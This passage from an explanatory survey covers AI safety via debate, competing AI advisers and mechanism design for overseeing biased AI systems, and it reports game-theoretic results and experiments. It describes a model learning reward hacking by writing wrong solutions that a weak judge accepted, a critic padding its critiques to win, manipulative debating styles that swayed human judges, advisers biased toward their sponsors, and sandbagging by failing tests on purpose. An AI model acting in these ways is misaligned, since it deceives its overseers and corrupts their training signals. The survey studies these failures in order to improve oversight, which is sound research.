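In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage were mostly followed by higher or lower productivity. One economist wants an increase and another opposes it, and the politician has time to check four historical cases from each. One side has 32 supporting cases and the other only 8, but both can produce four. The politician therefore learns nothing from the cases themselves, much as three good balls meant little when the sender had 50 to choose from.

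The politician can still learn which side has more cases by setting an arbitrary test. The politician ranks all possible sets of four cases at random, publishes the ranking, and lets the side that submits the higher-ranked set win. Each side submits its highest-ranked set. The side with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets and the other side from only 70, so the side with fewer cases wins 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2 percent of the time.

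This works even if neither economist knows what the other can show. For the case where they do know, Heckett and Conitzer find a more elaborate rule that is wrong less than 0.004 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the economists play the resulting game optimally and that the side that should win has many more arguments. The second assumption may not hold in a debate between a skilled liar and an honest expert. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that even determining whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

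### Debaters who must learn what the judge will accept

A theorem about an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched what developers would have to show before relying on debate. A system might avoid using a strong counterargument during training so that training never reinforces it, and the institute's researchers wrote that they did not yet know how to rule this out. They also limited their sketch to uses in which a few wrong answers would do little harm.

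Most theorems on debate also assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters use the judge's verdicts to learn how the judge decides, and they are never told which answers were right.

In one example, two debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. One debater, the proposer, chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, so the judge rules for the true answer whatever the other debater, the responder, says. If the proposer uses the other argument, the verdict depends on the responder's reply. The proposer changes its answer or argument only after it loses.

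Suppose the responder always gives in. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. It then wins every round and never corrects its answer. Earlier work measured a debater by its losses against the strongest possible opponent. By that measure, giving in is as good as any other strategy, because a perfect proposer would beat every responder. Lechner and colleagues instead count only losses in rounds that the responder could have won. A responder trained to minimise those losses argues back, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

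Even with this better measure, opposed debaters can do badly. In another example, they get half of all questions wrong in the worst case, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The cooperating pair choose their arguments together to learn as much as possible about the judge, more like a team of neutral investigators than advocates. But Lechner and colleagues assume the pair act in good faith. Trainers don't know which answers are right, so they could not simply reward the pair for giving them.

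Mistakes by the judge do more harm in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary machine learning, where a system that learns from labelled examples can eventually bring its error rate down to about the share of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues prove that each misjudged debate can lead to several wrong answers, even if the debaters cooperate. In one of their examples, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many questions they answer. If the judge gets an average of 100 debates wrong, the debaters make at least 150 mistakes on average.

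## Competing AI advisers and tests with real judges

In an AI debate, the trainers set the rewards so that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Someone who consults several commercial AI systems can't arrange this, because each system has whatever objectives its developer gave it. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when such a user can still do about as well as with a single adviser whose objectives fully match the user's. They extend Gentzkow and Kamenica's model of competing persuaders to conversations with AI advisers.

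### Biases that cancel out

In one example, a doctor consults AI advisers sponsored by rival drug companies. Suppose there are three companies. Each adviser values the patient's benefit but also gains 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Payoff of company A's adviser | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Payoff of company B's adviser | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
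| Payoff of company C's adviser | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average of the three advisers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Two of the three advisers want the wrong drug. But exactly one adviser gets the bonus whatever the doctor prescribes. Their average payoff is therefore always the patient's benefit plus 0.1, so it ranks the drugs correctly.

The general condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *wₖ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

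|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *wₖUₖ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action *a* and state *y*. Here *u* is the user's payoff, *Uᵢ* is the payoff of adviser *i*, and *ε* is the largest remaining error. In the example, each weight is one third, *c* is −0.1 and *ε* is zero. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

Each adviser first commits to a way of answering questions, as a developer does by releasing a trained model. The user then questions the advisers and acts on the answers. Collina and colleagues prove three theorems about the equilibria of this game, each under different assumptions.

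One theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user which action is best. In every equilibrium, the user's average payoff is then within 2*ε* of what that adviser would provide. This is because any one of the actual advisers could teach the user the best action by switching to the aligned adviser's answers. In equilibrium no adviser gains from switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average follows the user's payoff to within *ε* both before and after the switch, so the switch could raise the user's payoff by at most 2*ε*.

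Another theorem covers a user who can learn only roughly how good each action is. It assumes that the user honestly reports its current estimates in every round and usually picks the action that looks best. It also assumes that the user's information and the advisers' information are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The guarantee is weak for conversations of realistic length. With two actions, the published bound requires about 600 trillion rounds to ensure that the estimates are within 0.1 of the right values 99 percent of the time, although real conversations might reach that accuracy much sooner.

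In the last theorem, the user tests all the advisers and relies on the best one. The user again gets within 2*ε* of what an aligned adviser would provide, with no assumption about who knows what. If the chosen adviser did worse than that, any rival could win the user over by answering as an aligned adviser would, and at least one rival would gain from this. But the user has to measure in advance how well each adviser would serve the user's interests. That is hard when the advisers know much more than the user, which is the situation debate is meant for.

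Advisers with offsetting biases may not fully inform a decision-maker if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to the judge's. Of 90 defendants, 60 are guilty, so the judge convicts by default. A prosecutor who expects no opposition therefore reveals nothing. A defence lawyer who expects none gives a report that clears all 30 innocent defendants and 30 guilty ones, which is just convincing enough for the judge to acquit them all. The judge hears both advisers and acquits 30 guilty people. If the prosecutor had taken the defence's report into account, they would have gained by exposing those 30.

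### A bias that every adviser shares

Averaging removes only the biases that differ between advisers. Suppose a doctor asks two AI advisers whether patients need a certain drug, and 60 out of 100 do. The doctor gets a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Both advisers' sponsors sell versions of the drug and share the market, so each adviser gets 1 whenever the doctor prescribes it, whether or not the patient needs it.

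If both advisers always recommend the drug, the doctor learns nothing, prescribes it to everyone and is right for 60 of the 100 patients. Neither adviser gains by revealing who doesn't need it, since that would cut prescriptions from 100 to 60. So this is an equilibrium, although an aligned adviser would have led to 100 right decisions. Any weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is the same for patients who need the drug and those who don't, so *ε* is at least 0.5. The theorem's guarantee to the doctor is then at most 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Adding more advisers with the same bias would not help.

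(There is also an equilibrium in which both advisers reveal everything, but the doctor can't count on it.)

Now suppose an insurer sponsors one of the advisers, and that adviser gets a payoff of 1 whenever the doctor doesn't prescribe the drug. The average of the two advisers' payoffs is now always 0.5, so the condition still fails. Yet the advisers are completely opposed, so by Ravindran and Cui's theorem they reveal the truth. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It would hold here if each adviser put just 10 percent of its weight on the right decision, because five times the sum of their payoffs would then equal the doctor's payoff plus a constant. Using weights above 1, such as the five here, doesn't weaken the first and last theorems.

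Collina and colleagues also suggest that the condition could arise from failed attempts at alignment. If developers all try to align their advisers with the user's interests and their errors are independent, the errors average out. With three actions and three states, their formula requires 295 advisers for a 95 percent chance that the plain average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff everywhere. Developers who train on similar data or copy each other's methods may instead err in the same direction, and then no number of advisers is enough.

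Their experiments contain a hint of such a shared error. They gave a language model 100 rewordings of a prompt asking it to rate films as an average viewer would, and compared the ratings with those of real viewers. If the errors had been independent and averaged zero, averaging the 100 sets of ratings would have removed about 99 percent of the typical squared error. Instead, the plain average did worse than the best single set of ratings. A weighted average, with weights fitted to the viewers' ratings, had about 71 percent less squared error than the best single set. In a similar test with 1,000 moral scenarios, where another language model prompt stood in for the human, the weighted average had about 52 percent less.

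These tests show that good weights can exist, but they don't show that competition leads AI systems to tell the truth. To study competition, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for small tables of payoffs with up to six advisers. The user always got at least as much as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases a second adviser raised the user's payoff substantially. No AI system tried to persuade anyone in these simulations.

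### Rewards that depend on both systems

Unlike a doctor, trainers can make one AI system's reward depend on what another does. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study two AI systems that each take an action. Both know the right action, but each has a bias that the trainer doesn't know.

Suppose two systems each set the width of an unsprayed strip beside a field, and the right width is 50 metres. One system wants 60 metres and the other wants 40. Each system's loss is the square of the difference between the width it sets and the width it wants, so without further rewards they choose 60 and 40. The trainer knows only that the two biases are equal and opposite. Here, Bergemann and colleagues' formula amounts to a penalty for disagreement, for example 4.5 times the squared difference between the two chosen widths. The systems then choose 51 and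 49. A larger penalty can bring both widths as close to 50 as the trainer wants.

A penalty for disagreement doesn't by itself determine which width the systems agree on. It works here because their biases are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. If both systems wanted an extra 10 metres, both would choose 60 and pay no penalty. If one wanted 10 metres more and the other 4 metres less, they would choose 53.7 and 52.3 metres, because their average bias of 3 metres would remain.

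The trainer can adjust the rewards for unequal biases if it knows how they are related, for example that the second is always minus 0.4 times the first. In general, the biases must lie on a known curve on which one falls as the other rises. The gap between the two actions then shows where the biases lie on the curve, and the rewards can correct for them. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on any such curve, in which case the trainer can't get this close to the ideal result.

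They treat an AI system's capabilities much like verifiable evidence. An able system can fail a test on purpose, but a less able one can't fake a pass. A debater that points out no flaw in its opponent's argument is like the silent pesticide maker who may or may not have a test result. The debater may be unable to find a flaw, or it may be hiding that it can.

### Debate against one adviser

Experiments on AI debate usually compare it with two alternatives. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. In the judge-alone baseline, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers.

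Neither a consultant nor a judge working alone is quite a neutral investigator, because a consultant is an advocate without an opponent and a judge alone may have no evidence to investigate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of AI is structured like consultancy, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But an everyday assistant chooses its own answer, while a consultant in these tests is assigned the wrong one half the time. If an assistant chooses correctly 90 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 90 percent of the time. The same judge would be right only half the time if the answers were assigned.

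In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters, but not the judges, could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotes that were genuine. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
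|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | At least 89 (expected) |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 | 93 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The conditions were close to those of Milgrom and Roberts's theorem, because the opposed parties knew the full text of the story and could not forge quotes. The last column comes closest to a neutral investigator with the same information as the advocates. Human judges who heard a debate were nearly as accurate as that, but language model judges were much less accurate.

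The same year, Kenton and co-authors tested weaker judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains from debate over consultancy, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The gains were weak or absent when the judge could see all the relevant information. This suggests that part of the benefit in the story experiments came from supplying missing facts, as in the economic models, and not from helping the judge reason.

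### Newer results

Elasky and colleagues did not assign the models sides to argue. One model solved a coding problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate version, a critic also agreed or disagreed with the solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two.

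The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Because this critic was free to agree, the result supports getting a second opinion more than having an opponent.

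In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also found that people gained from debate. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose them so that about half of each group started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among those who read a debate. It went from 51 to 49 percent among those who questioned a consultant, a change well within chance. The percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be chance. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence.

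The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The theorems on debate hold even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, as long as the judge can check the last claim. A model that can't check it may judge less accurately after hearing a skilful case for the wrong answer.

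Those experiments used debate to help a judge with one decision. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it for training, as Irving and colleagues had proposed. In RLAIF, one AI model's verdicts serve as rewards for training another. One model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. Without a critic, the first model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic trained to win against the first model, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

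Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent when the trainers rewarded the model using the true answers. The lasting reliability matters more than the 2-point gain in peak accuracy, because trainers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

### Judges who respond to style

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people have similar weaknesses.

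The researchers had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 in all. In the altered debates, one side argued manipulatively by repeating an early framing of the case, padding its argument, committing logical fallacies or using jargon. The manipulative side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Both sides had to keep to the facts of the story. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

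The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so an unselected manipulation might shift verdicts less. They also told the debaters to use these styles, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn them in training.

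Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This gap may have little to do with speaking order, because the order was fixed within each of the four stories. The two stories in which the accusing side spoke second may have been harder.

The main result casts doubt on the premise that a judge's mistakes don't depend on how an advocate presents the case. The economic models usually assume that the decision-maker sees through predictable exaggeration, and Collina and colleagues also assume that the user draws the right conclusions from what it hears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for people who disagree, but they treat the chance of each answer as fixed. If a debater can change that chance by padding an argument, training may reward padding. Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting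 a lie may then no longer hold.

Some participants corrected for the manipulation. Only 30 percent could later say which side had used it, and they chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. Liu and colleagues recommend modelling people's systematic biases, and suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other explanations. But this doesn't prove that a checklist would help, since better judges may look for physical evidence anyway.

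Carro and colleagues combined the individual verdicts of several human judges by majority vote, and accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is independently right 58 percent of the time, the majority is right about 62 percent of the time. But if a manipulative style lowers each judge's accuracy by 9 points, to 49 percent, the majority is right slightly less often than a single judge.
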